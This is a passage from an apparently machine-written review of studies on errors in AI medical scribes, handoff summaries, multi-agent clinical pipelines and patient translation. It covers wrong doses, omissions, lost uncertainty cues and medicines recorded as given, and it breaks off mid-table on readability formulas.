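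Commercial scribes may also handle background noise better than this pipeline. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rates all six products as excellent at handling it. That rating reflects whether they kept irrelevant sounds out of the note and doesn't cover whether noise altered a dose. However, one product handled interruptions poorly, and two handled multiple speakers poorly.

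### Measuring error propagation

Jiang and colleagues also calculated how many factual errors the noise caused in the final output for each error it added to the transcript:

> ErrProp = 100 × new factual errors in the output / additional word errors in the transcript

Compared with the clean recording, the mildest steady noise produced about 2.7 new factual errors for every additional word error (a result of 272.83). The loudest background speech produced only about 0.1 (a result of 10.53), because it added so many word errors that most had no separate effect on the facts.

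The value of 272.83 seems to contradict Anderson and colleagues, who found that only a fifth of transcript errors reached the note. But the formula can produce high values even if most word errors do no harm, for three reasons:

- A changed fact counts twice. If "three flights" becomes "three steps", the output contains one false claim and lacks one true claim.
- The denominator is a net figure. If noise adds 12 word errors to a transcript but happens to remove 10 others, only two count as additional, although any of the 12 could cause a factual error.
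- The numerator counts errors that appear in the noisy version and ignores those that disappear. Noise that merely replaced some errors with others would still raise the result.

The measure is useful as a warning that a small change in word error rate can accompany many changes in content, but a hospital could not apply it as a multiplier to its own transcripts. For medicines, it would be more informative to trace individual errors, as Anderson and colleagues did, and to report how often a dose that is wrong in the transcript is also wrong in the note.

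### Requiring a quotation for every critical fact

The original pipeline instructed the language model to support critical statements, such as allergies, with exact quotations from the transcript. Jiang and colleagues then built a version that enforces this requirement. A drafting model fills in the fields and attaches the quotations, and a second copy of the same model, the verifier, removes anything the transcript doesn't support. Finally, a simple program discards any quotation that doesn't match the transcript character for character. If a high-stakes field has no valid quotation left, the program empties it.

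The researchers tested this repair only at the loudest noise level.

| Measure | Type of noise | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | Speech | 91.54% | 70.96% |
| Unsafe outputs | Steady | 40.44% | 33.46% |
| New false safety flags | Speech | 92.28% | 83.82% |
| New false safety flags | Steady | 66.18% | 51.84% |

All four figures improved, but none came close to the results without noise. The error-propagation measure for background speech hardly changed, going from 10.53 to 10.62. According to the paper, this is because the repair removes unsupported critical statements and leaves less important errors alone.

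Like other checks against a step's input, the repair cannot catch an error already in that input. If the transcript wrongly includes "I take Metformin", the drafting model can quote that sentence exactly, and the error passes every check.

Emptying a field turns a possible fabrication into a visible omission, which is usually safer. But this repair could delete a correct dose if the drafting model quotes it with a small change, such as "10 mg" where the transcript has "ten milligrams". In a quiet room, where there are fewer errors to remove, these deletions might outweigh the benefit.

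### Doses that nobody says aloud

Even a perfect transcript may not contain the dose. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten pharmacists acted out interviews about patients' medicines and recorded them with camera glasses. The medicine packets were present in every interview. A scribe built on Google's Gemini then processed 100 recordings twice, once with the video and once with the audio alone.

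| Detail | Correct with audio only | Correct with video |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the medicine | 80% | 98% |
| Strength and form | 28% | 97% |
| Dosing directions | 91% | 99% |
| Reason for treatment | 99% | 99% |

Most of the difference between audio and video came from omissions, so the 28% is not a rate of mishearing. There were 358 omissions with audio alone and 10 with video, largely because people could see the strength on the packet and had no reason to read it out. Wrong entries fell only from 52 to 36 with video, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had also refined their instructions using video recordings, which may have put the audio version at a disadvantage.

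Video also introduced new errors, in which the scribe substituted plausible details for the correct ones. It recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, a medicine to take "when required" as one or two tablets at night, and a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. Reading each medicine's name and strength aloud might be a cheaper way for clinicians to close much of the gap, though Menz and colleagues did not test this.

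### Several languages in one consultation

Speech recognition becomes harder when speakers mix languages. A doctor in India might give a drug's name and strength in English and its frequency in Hindi. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed people at four organisations that develop or deploy scribes there. One interviewee said the audio was poor or too noisy in half the cases. Another said that a language model used to judge transcripts had missed dosages, drug names and spoken numbers, so the evaluation was also unreliable for these important details.

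Models developed in Western countries may also lack local brand names in their vocabulary. Conversation style could add to the risk of transcription errors. In a simulated Indian dataset, patients agreed without asking anything further in 64% of their turns, compared with 18% and 21% in two Western datasets. If real consultations are similar, fewer doses are discussed twice, so a speech recogniser more often has only one chance to transcribe a dose correctly.

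No one knows how often this leads to wrong doses. Jaiswal and colleagues did not measure scribe errors, and they found no large public dataset of real Indian consultations that could be used to measure them. The four organisations evaluate their products with different measures, ranging from keyword errors to cost and speed, so hospitals cannot compare the results.

*Ambient AI Documentation in Mixed-Language Encounters* evaluates an AI scribe on 24 re-enacted primary-care conversations. The median transcript error rate was 4% for Spanish-English conversations and 9% for Mandarin-English ones, with outliers as high as 67%. In the Mandarin-English conversations, the scribe often omitted words where the speaker switched languages. If a speaker switches between a drug's name and its frequency, the transcript could lose the frequency, such as "once a week", from the instructions.

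An interpreter adds a step to the conversation before the scribe begins. Rabotin (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, planted 20 interpreter errors in five scripted Spanish–English consultations. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Errors in interpreting the patient's Spanish reached the notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than errors in interpreting the clinician's English (3 and 2 out of 10). The scribes probably relied more on the English speech, but the study examined only the final notes, so Rabotin could not separate the effects of transcription and note writing.

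In one scenario, the clinician prescribed a stronger steroid cream and told the patient not to use it for more than 10 days, but the interpreter left out the limit. One scribe's note also omitted the limit, while the other included it even though the patient had never heard it in Spanish.

In a similar mismatch, the clinician recommended two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol (paracetamol) every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes recorded six hours. The notes match the clinician's words, and the study did not count this as propagation. But the patient may take the drug too often, and anyone who reads the note will assume that the patient received the right instruction. A medication instruction can therefore have two conflicting sources, so the note should show what the clinician intended and, if it differs, what the patient was told.

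### A census of three commercial scribes

Unlike the noise experiment, which used a pipeline built for research, *One note in three* tested products that clinics can buy. In that August 2026 census, 31.3% of 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. The 142 consultations were 57 from UK primary care with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 simulated US visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote.

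Two of the scribes processed replayed audio. The third received a written transcript, so it skipped speech recognition, and it had the lowest share of notes with a failure, at 21.3%, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the others. Speech recognition errors may explain some of this gap, but so may other differences between the products.

The scribe that worked from text still made serious mistakes, which must have arisen in the writing step. In the example mentioned earlier, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. The correct transcript contained both statements, and the model treated the retracted one as the decision. With a medicine, the same error would make the patient's record list a drug that nobody prescribed.

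The largest group of failures involved allergies and medication lists, with 111 findings from 33 consultations. Several searches could find the same problem, so these findings represent roughly 47 distinct errors. The table lists four cases from this group and, in the last row, a status error from another group.

| What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
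| Clinician advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times daily | Plausible substitution |
| Patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure medicine | Plausible substitution |
| Clinician prescribed Cetraben, a skin moisturiser | Cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth | Plausible substitution |
| Patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | Aspirin allergy | Fabrication |
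| Clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics | Both antibiotics as issued prescriptions | Status error |

All five notes came from the scribes that worked from audio. Cetraben and cetirizine start with similar sounds, so mishearing is a likely cause of that error. The paracetamol error is an omission. The note correctly gives "500 mg" and "four times" but leaves out "two tablets", which halves the dose. Software that searches for unfamiliar numbers would miss this error because every number in the note is correct.

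The invented aspirin allergy may be the most dangerous of these cases. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who trusts the note might withhold it. With no audible answer, the scribe could have left the field blank or marked it unclear.

### How the researchers verified the failures

Language models carried out most of the census. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a specific kind of error and once for any other error. It found 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to review.

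Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then examined each candidate with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. After this step, 618 candidates remained, about one in ten.

Clinicians checked small samples of candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified failures, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, so most of the reported failures are probably real. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the models had rated as important and then rejected, and the clinicians considered all 13 genuine errors. The models may therefore have been too strict, but the clinicians may also have tended to agree with any error shown to them, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items.

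### How the counting standard changes the rate

To test how much the strict instruction mattered, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same. The new instruction was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

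| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient, raised the share of verified candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the lenient instruction, the paper's title would have reported errors in close to every note. Neither figure is the true error rate, because someone has to choose how serious a flaw must be to count as an error. The two standards agreed on the clearest cases. The lenient review kept all 134 candidates that the full strict procedure had verified and added 889 more.

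The strict standard also affected some kinds of medication error more than others. Across the census, the reviewers verified 32.2% of candidates that involved a wrong dose or measured value, but only 6.1% of omissions and 4.5% of plans or possibilities recorded as done or definite. Reviewers can check a dose directly against the transcript, but whether a note needed to mention a side effect is a matter of judgement, which gives a strict reviewer a reason to reject the candidate. The census therefore probably undercounts missing adverse effects and wrong treatment status more than wrong doses.

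The location of a fact raises a similar problem. Of the 40 rejected omissions the researchers examined, 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. If a penicillin reaction is in the narrative but missing from the allergy field, a prescriber who checks only that field will miss it.

Such choices help explain why published studies disagree about omissions, which made up 23.1% of verified failures in the census but 76.3% of the errors found by Anderson and colleagues. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reported a share of 83.8% across seven scribes and eight simulated UK consultations. Doctors in that study rated 18.8% of hallucinations as severe, compared with 5.3% of omissions, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of all severe errors.

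Studies report more similar results when they count the same thing. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. Medical Economics (2026) reports a comparable figure, 18%, from a study in which physicians reviewed 356 notes from real visits. That study also found 94.7% of the notes free of significant errors. This seemingly much better result isn't directly comparable with the census because it uses a different threshold, counting only significant errors, and because the physicians may have missed some errors when assessing notes from their own visits.

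*One note in three* does not compare the scribes' notes with notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so it cannot show whether the scribes made documentation better or worse. Its authors work for a company that builds evaluation tools, which gives them a commercial interest in arguing that scribes need independent evaluation. However, they have published their instructions and the evidence for all 618 findings, so others can repeat the count with a different standard.

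### What doctors report from real visits

Doctors who use a scribe every day see errors that a simulation may not include. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that doctors at a large US hospital system submitted through the scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025. The 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 patient visits and left 467 written comments.

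The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5%), was medication errors, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses, made-up details and unclear instructions for changing a dose gradually. This confirms that the medication errors seen in simulations also occur with real patients.

However, the 18.5% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many notes contain a medication error. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left comments, and one of them wrote 151. The second-largest group concerned sleep medicine, apparently because a single sleep specialist commented so often. If that doctor had been an oncologist, the medication group might have been much larger.

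Comments also depend on what doctors notice and choose to report. A plausible but wrong dose is easier to miss than a misspelled drug name, and a doctor who notices it can correct the note in seconds without leaving a comment. Dividing the 72 comments by the 50,123 visits gives 0.14%, which would be the rate of medication errors only if doctors had found and reported every error, with one comment per affected visit.

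## When models read notes and handoffs written by models

After a clinician signs a note written by an AI scribe, it joins the record alongside notes that people typed. A model that later summarises the record uses both as evidence. If the scribe wrote "nifedipine" where the patient said "ibuprofen", nothing in particular marks that line as unreliable, and the clinic may already have deleted the recording that would show the error.

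One model's output can thus become another's input, and with some products this can happen after a single shift. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes an assistant that summarises notes from a cardiothoracic intensive care unit and puts the summary in the handoff section of the health record. The software company Corti offers an agent for nursing handoffs, and its *Consolidate patient information for easy handoffs* lists earlier handoff summaries among the agent's possible inputs. One handoff summary can therefore become input for the next, although Corti requires the receiving nurse to verify each one.

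Models can also read model-written discharge summaries during a patient's next hospital stay. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries in the Stanford pilot as safe, with rare errors. But Hughes reports that the researchers consider high omission rates the biggest remaining hurdle.

The main experiments on this loop use real hospital notes but track diagnoses rather than medicines. A small study of recorded phone calls gives the most direct evidence on the status of medicines at handoff. Research on agents that pool their opinions relies mostly on exam-style questions.

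### Extra summaries in the record

Liu and colleagues tested how AI-written text already in a patient's record affects the hospital summary. They took 300 admissions, one per patient, from MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records that predates language models. Seven reader models wrote the hospital-course section of each discharge summary, and the researchers compared these sections with the one the patient's own clinician had written.

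The researchers then inserted text between the original notes in copies of the records. For some copies, Qwen3.8-27B wrote summaries of the notes up to that point, some as private working notes and some as formal handovers. Other copies received the same amount of text in the same positions, either copied from earlier human notes or consisting of boilerplate without patient facts. The inserted text made up between 5% and 50% of the final record.

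Copied text and boilerplate made little difference to the later summary, but the AI-written summaries made it slightly worse. The table compares AI-written summaries with copied problem-list text for the main reader model, Gemma-4-26B.

| Change in the later summary | Inserted text is 10% of the record | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording with the clinician's version, in points out of 100 | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
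| Number of claims | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Share of claims that the clinician's version supports, in percentage points | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Share of claims that it contradicts, in percentage points | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Accuracy rating from an LLM judge, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

The overlap in wording fell for all seven readers, by 0.66 to 1.13 points when the inserted text made up a quarter of the record. Qwen also read records containing its own summaries, and did no better or worse than the main reader.

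To test whether AI-written wording itself harms the next model's summary, Liu and colleagues had Qwen reword the copied notes while keeping their content. The overlap changed by at most 0.07 points, so the damage came from what the AI summaries contained. This test used a single rewording, unlike the repeated rephrasing described earlier. It measured only the next model's summary and didn't check whether each fact in the reworded notes was still right.

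The effect is small, about half the ordinary variation between two runs on the same record. It also doesn't amount to a rise in false statements. The share of contradicted claims hardly changed, and because the researchers checked claims against the clinician's summary, a true detail from the record counts as unsupported if the clinician left it out.

The more likely change is in which information the next model selects. An AI summary repeats what a model picked out, rather than what clinicians considered important, as a copied problem list does, and the next model may give repeated items more weight. The prompt's instruction to prefer more supporting detail over repeating the key points probably also contributed to Qwen's choices. A short summary could therefore omit a current treatment and include a minor one that happened to appear twice.

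Every inserted summary drew only on the original notes, not on earlier AI summaries, so the experiment covers one turn of the loop. The researchers leave repeated turns to future work.

### Possible diagnoses that nobody had considered

The planted diagnoses described earlier come from the same study. Liu and colleagues looked at what they call a diagnostic overcall, in which a model documents a possible diagnosis that the record doesn't support and that a clinician would have left out. The model doesn't have to invent anything outright to do this. In their example, a clinician mentions a cancer's return only because the patient has asked about it many times, and writes that it is unlikely. A model could then list it as something the team is actively considering.

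For each record, the researchers chose a diagnosis that was absent from the patient's diagnosis codes and, as far as their search could tell, from the notes. They called a diagnosis "related" if it was at least twice as common as usual among patients with the same main illness, and "unrelated" if it was less than half as common as usual. Qwen reworded one passage neutrally to make the control version, then added the diagnosis to that passage as a possibility to make the altered version. The researchers counted an error as propagated only if the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered version but not in that of the control.

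| Reader model | Related diagnoses propagated | Unrelated diagnoses propagated | Rated accuracy on the original records (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

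The gap between related and unrelated diagnoses for the main reader could be due to chance. The differences between models are much larger, and the two rated most accurate propagated the most unsupported diagnoses, perhaps because they included more of what the notes contained. A hospital that picks a summariser for its accuracy rating could therefore pick one that spreads the most of them.

Nearly all the propagated diagnoses were still hedged. The readers had instructions to write only from the notes and to keep every "possible", so a reader that passed on a planted diagnosis had followed its instructions and accurately summarized a faulty record.

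The length of the planted text seems to matter as well. When Nemotron wrote the insertions instead of Qwen, the main reader's rates fell to 10.2% for related diagnoses and 8.3% for unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, compared with Qwen's 16. Among insertions of 7 to 12 words, the reader's rates were almost equal for the two models' text, at about 14%, though these subgroups were small. A possibility that a scribe discusses at length may therefore be more likely to propagate than one it mentions briefly.

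A hospital that tracked only the average quality of its summaries would not have noticed the problem. Liu and colleagues compared summaries of the altered and control records on five standard measures of general quality, making 70 comparisons across readers and types of diagnosis. Two showed a difference beyond the 95% margin of error, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

### What the clinician found

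A clinician among the authors reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair came from the altered record. For 22 of the pairs, the clinician and the LLM evaluator agreed on whether the diagnosis had propagated, so the automated count looks sound.

The evidence for the insertions was weaker. The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 to be overcalls and considered most of the others reasonable given the record. The search for existing mentions used the official code titles and a list of synonyms, so it could miss a condition that the notes described in other words. More than 94% of Qwen's insertions also reproduced the code title exactly, which is not how clinicians usually write.

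Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls propagated, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers chose half the sample from cases the evaluator had marked as propagated, so the 50% is not an estimate of how often overcalls propagate. But it suggests that the flawed insertions weren't the only ones that propagated.

The experiment planted diagnoses rather than doses. The rest of the record usually didn't mention the planted diagnosis, so nothing contradicted it. But if one note gives the wrong dose of amlodipine, a prescription and several older notes may give the right one. The reader model might then repeat the most frequent value, use the newest or mention the conflict.

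A dose that a doctor has just changed is closer to the experiment's conditions, since the scribe's note may be the only record of it. But notes rarely label a dose "possible", which would prompt the next reader to check it. The 24.6% could therefore be too high or too low for doses.

### Whether "possible" survives a handoff summary

Liu and colleagues found that hedges on planted diagnoses nearly always survived. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found far more loss when they tracked the certainty of statements already in clinical documents. Their benchmark contains 1,200 documents, including parts of discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Software marked 9,184 pairs, each linking a finding, such as "pneumonia", to the words that express its certainty, such as "possible".

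The software sorted the pairs into five levels, from findings the writer firmly rules out ("no evidence of"), through probable, possible and unclear findings, to those mentioned only as something to check for. Three models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) wrote a handoff summary for clinicians and a plain-language version for patients from each document. Du and colleagues gave the models only the task in one condition, and in another also told them to add no new interpretations and to preserve uncertain statements.

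| Task and instruction | Finding still mentioned | Same certainty, if mentioned | Cue removed and finding stated as definite, if mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff summary, task only | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Handoff summary, told to keep uncertainty | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, task only | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, told to keep uncertainty | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

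The ranges cover the three models. For each model, multiplying a row's first two percentages gives the share of findings that were kept with their certainty unchanged. For handoff summaries, this share was 23% to 24% without the extra instruction and 33% to 42% with it. A short summary has to leave some findings out, so the share of mentioned findings whose certainty changed is the better measure of distortion.

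Gemini doesn't reliably keep hedges when it shortens or simplifies text, and misunderstanding them explains only part of the loss. When Du and colleagues asked it to identify the level of certainty in single statements, it was right 78.4% of the time and had most trouble with "possible". When they asked it to order five statements by certainty, it got the whole order right in 48% of cases.

The rates probably overstate how often "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". About 35% of the pairs are negations, and the published results don't separate them from hedges. If the scoring relied on the original list of cue words, a rewording such as "you do not have pneumonia" might count as a lost cue. Two authors checked a sample of pairs and judged that the software had extracted 82% of them correctly. The outcome categories also don't account for 7% to 16% of the mentioned findings.

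These problems may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Liu and colleagues reported hardening as a share of all record pairs, including those in which the summary omitted the diagnosis. Among diagnoses that did reach the summary, the highest rate is about 7%, still far below the 24% to 29% that Du and colleagues found with a similar instruction. Liu and colleagues used an LLM evaluator that had to support each label with a quotation. This method should detect reworded hedges better than a search for listed words. Their planted hedges were also full, explicit phrases, whereas real notes often use a question mark or "r/o" for "rule out".

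Both studies found that general measures miss this kind of error. Du and colleagues' summaries scored around 82% on a standard measure of similarity in meaning in every condition, including those where the models removed the most hedges.

Certainty matters for medicines mainly when a note links a drug to an adverse effect, as in "rash, possibly due to penicillin". The benchmark covers diagnoses and findings in general and has no separate figures for such links.

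### From "ready" to "given"

At a handoff, the status of a medicine often changes within minutes, and the next team acts on whatever the summary lists. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied calls about patients with a suspected severe heart attack who needed a procedure that the first hospital couldn't perform. The doctor who accepts the patient by phone may not treat them on arrival, and the receiving team can't easily access the recording.

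The study used 31 calls to Vanderbilt University Medical Center from the first half of 2024. Whisper transcribed each call, and GPT-4o summarized the uncorrected transcript, with fields for medicines administered, minutes since the chest pain began, ECG findings, laboratory results and vital signs. Two resident doctors then listened to each call and rated the summary.

Several times, the referring doctor said a medicine was being considered or was ready, and the summary listed it as given. Wrenn and colleagues don't report how many times this happened or name the drugs. If the drug is a blood thinner such as heparin, a team that believes the patient has already received it may hold back a dose the patient needs. Vital signs come with numbers that the receiving doctor can interpret, as the researchers point out, but nothing else in the summary shows whether someone gave a drug.

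The prompt may have encouraged the error. It called for a list of all medicines "administered thus far" but had no field for those under discussion. A model with only one list of medicines to fill is likely to put heparin there if the input mentions it. A field for planned treatments might help, though the study tested only this prompt.

In two errors described earlier, GPT-4 recorded ordered acetaminophen as given, and a scribe recorded a retracted splint as applied. Models may therefore tend to record treatments as completed without evidence that they were given. But none of the studies counted the reverse error, in which a treatment was given but recorded as planned, so the pattern could partly reflect which errors reviewers notice.

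Two of the 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order, and seven inferred times that nobody had mentioned in the call. To fill in the field for minutes since the chest pain began, the model had to work out an interval, sometimes without knowing when the call took place. Timing matters for medicines too, because "heparin given" is of limited use to the next doctor without the time of the dose.

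The average rating across all qualities was still 4.6 out of 5, with 4.4 for freedom from hallucinations. The residents marked summaries down for clinically sound inferences, such as calling a patient unstable based on the vital signs, so the lower score doesn't reflect only dangerous errors. Their ratings also agreed only slightly. The researchers had no human-written summaries for comparison, and they picked calls with complete clinical information, so results may be worse on real calls with gaps.

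Transcription errors are unlikely to explain most of these mistakes. The researchers checked six transcripts and found that 1.4% of words were wrong, but they did not check whether any of those words were drug names or words such as "ready".

### Handoff forms with room for changes

A form can reduce the pressure to put every medicine in one list. The American Thoracic Society's *ICU to Ward Transfer Summary* (2024) sets out ICU-PAUSE, a template for patients who move from intensive care to an ordinary ward. Its section for "unprescribing" and high-risk medicines has fields for changes to the patient's home medicines, for anticoagulation (blood thinners) and for the dose of any treatment to prevent clots. If the patient receives no clot prevention, the form has a space for the reason, so the next team can tell whether it was left out deliberately or by mistake.

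The invented patient's amlodipine would fit under changes to home medicines. The form also requires the working diagnosis, the alternatives and a rating of the diagnosis as highly certain, somewhat uncertain or markedly uncertain. A model that removes "possible" from the text would still have to choose one of these ratings, and a reader could compare that rating with the text. A model could still fill in the correct field but enter the wrong dose.

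The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *ICU-Ward Handoff Tool Is Easily Implemented and Adapted* reports that staff are encouraged to fill in ICU-PAUSE throughout the stay instead of waiting for the transfer. This spreads out the work and captures early events while people remember them. If a language model updated the handoff by rewriting the previous day's version, a ten-day stay would create a ten-step chain, and an error from the second day could reach the ward. If the model instead drafted each version from the original notes, errors in the previous version wouldn't automatically carry over.

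*PAUSE-Agents* (Amagai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline of several AI agents for handoff briefs from intensive care to the ward, with a clinician in the loop. The name suggests a link to the ICU-PAUSE template. Dividing the work could give one agent the sole job of finding medication changes, which are easy to overlook in a long stay. It also means that one agent may have passed a wrong medication status to another before the clinician reads the brief.

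*Generative artificial intelligence summaries* reports a small trial of handoff summaries within the emergency department. GPT-4 wrote the summaries in the format of I-PASS, a widely used handoff structure, and emergency clinicians rated 50 of them during their shifts. They raised safety concerns about three (6%). Six comments described missing medicines, laboratory results or other essential details, and eight disagreed with how GPT-4 had described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. Busy clinicians may have missed other errors, so the 6% is best read as a minimum.

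Chen and colleagues, whose nursing handover tool runs in three Taiwanese hospitals, plan to compare the model's drafts with the versions that nurses finally approve. That comparison would show which errors nurses remove before the next shift reads the handover. Someone would still have to check the approved versions against the record to count the errors that remain.

### Merging the views of several agents

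A pipeline with several agents needs a step that combines their contributions into one text. *MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined how much information is lost in that step. The study ran six systems in which copies of a model act as specialists, discuss a case and reach a joint conclusion. The 3,600 cases came from six question sets, three text-only and three with medical images.

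For each case, an auditor model identified the facts needed for a correct diagnosis and checked whether the conclusion still included them. The average share of missing facts ranged from 11% to 63% across the six systems and exceeded 40% in four of them. Facts disappeared mainly when one agent combined what the others had written.

In systems that held further rounds of discussion, 70.3% of the key facts were present in the second round, and the share then remained stable. Agents can recover a lost fact this way only if they can still see the case or the earlier contributions, which they cannot do in a handoff pipeline that passes on only the merged text.

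But missing facts didn't necessarily make the answer wrong. The table shows the results for one of the sets, multiple-choice questions based on medical licensing exams.

| System | Key facts missing from the conclusion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| HealthcareAgent | 10% | 66% |
| ReConcile | 33% | 90% |
| ColaCare | 52% | 87% |
| MedAgents | 54% | 88% |
| MDAgents | 57% | 79% |
| MAC | 75% | 87% |

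HealthcareAgent kept the most facts and gave the fewest correct answers. When Gu and colleagues classified failures by hand, they attributed only 1.7% to the loss of key correct information. An exam answer can be right without mentioning the patient's age or potassium level, but a handoff is meant to pass such facts on. If the merged text leaves out the penicillin rash, the handoff is inadequate even if the diagnosis is correct. The study shows how easily a merging step loses detail, but its percentages can't be used as omission rates for handoffs.

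Gu and colleagues also looked at disagreements between agents, which could arise if one agent noticed the penicillin rash and three others recommended a penicillin. In the published averages, a correct minority overturned an incorrect majority in only 0.4% to 2.3% of cases, while a correct minority gave way in 24% to 38%.

The larger figure is doubtful. For most systems, the study's four categories of opinion change add up to 100% of cases, even though the agents often agreed from the start. On the hardest questions, no system answered more than 27% correctly, yet for most systems the study classifies about 80% of cases as a correct minority giving way. In many of these cases, every agent was probably wrong. The finding that correction rarely succeeded is more believable, and it fits the earlier evidence that copies of a model share their mistakes. On the text questions, the auditor also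 came from the same model family as the agents, so it may have overlooked some of the same facts.

A system with several agents can still do better than a single model. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that a multi-agent system recommending treatment after a stroke had an omission rate of 24.5% and a hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 38.5% and 33.6% for a single model. Gu and colleagues instead followed facts through the discussion between agents. The two results can both be true if the agents together find more than one model does, then lose part of it when they merge their findings.

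### Keeping the original notes beside the summary

A model can read a summary, the original record, or both. *AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using agents that search a hospital database step by step and then predict clinical decisions, such as diagnoses or prescriptions. One method repeatedly replaced the agent's search history with a summary. The researchers' own method kept the full history and added a summary, which the model revised using everything it had found so far.

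| Model | Full history | Summary in place of the history | Full history and revised summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.196 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.243 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.261 |

The scores combine precision and recall, and the maximum is 1. A summary raised the scores of the two smaller Qwen models, which presumably handled the long history poorly, but it lowered Grok's score by more than 10%. Adding the revised summary to the full history gave the best average for each model in the table. Compared with the full history alone, it also raised the score for predicting prescriptions from 0.076 to 0.113 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.169 to 0.185 for Grok. Some of the gain may come from the better summary rather than the retained history, because the method changed both.

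Liao and colleagues attribute the losses partly to details that seem irrelevant when the agent first finds them. A summary written on the second day of a hospital stay might reasonably omit that the patient once stopped amlodipine because of ankle swelling. If the patient's blood pressure rises on the fifth day and the team is choosing a drug to treat it, that detail matters, and a model that still has the original note can find it.

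## Plain-language rewriting and translation for patients

A clinician who doubts a handoff summary can often open the original note, but a patient at home usually has only the instruction sheet. If the sheet wrongly says "methotrexate once a day", the patient may take the tablets daily without anyone else reading the sentence. A patient who can't read English also can't check a translated sheet against the English version.

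Without machine translation, patients often get no translation, and instructions they can't read can also lead to a wrong dose. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their discharge instructions in it. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional translation takes 90 to 120 minutes at best and commonly several days.

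Most of the studies here tested a single translation step on clinical text. The main plain-language experiment used partly synthetic health records that included no medicines, and the most detailed back-translation experiment used farm machinery manuals.

### Readability against precision

Plain-language rewriting shortens sentences and replaces technical words. A safe medication instruction needs a number, a unit and a frequency, and often a condition or a warning as well, all of which make the text longer. Hospitals commonly measure readability with a formula such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

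> grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula gives these grades for three versions of an instruction:

| Instruction | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Take methotrexate once a week, and never take it daily." | 6.0 |
| "Take methotrexate once a week." | 5.2 |
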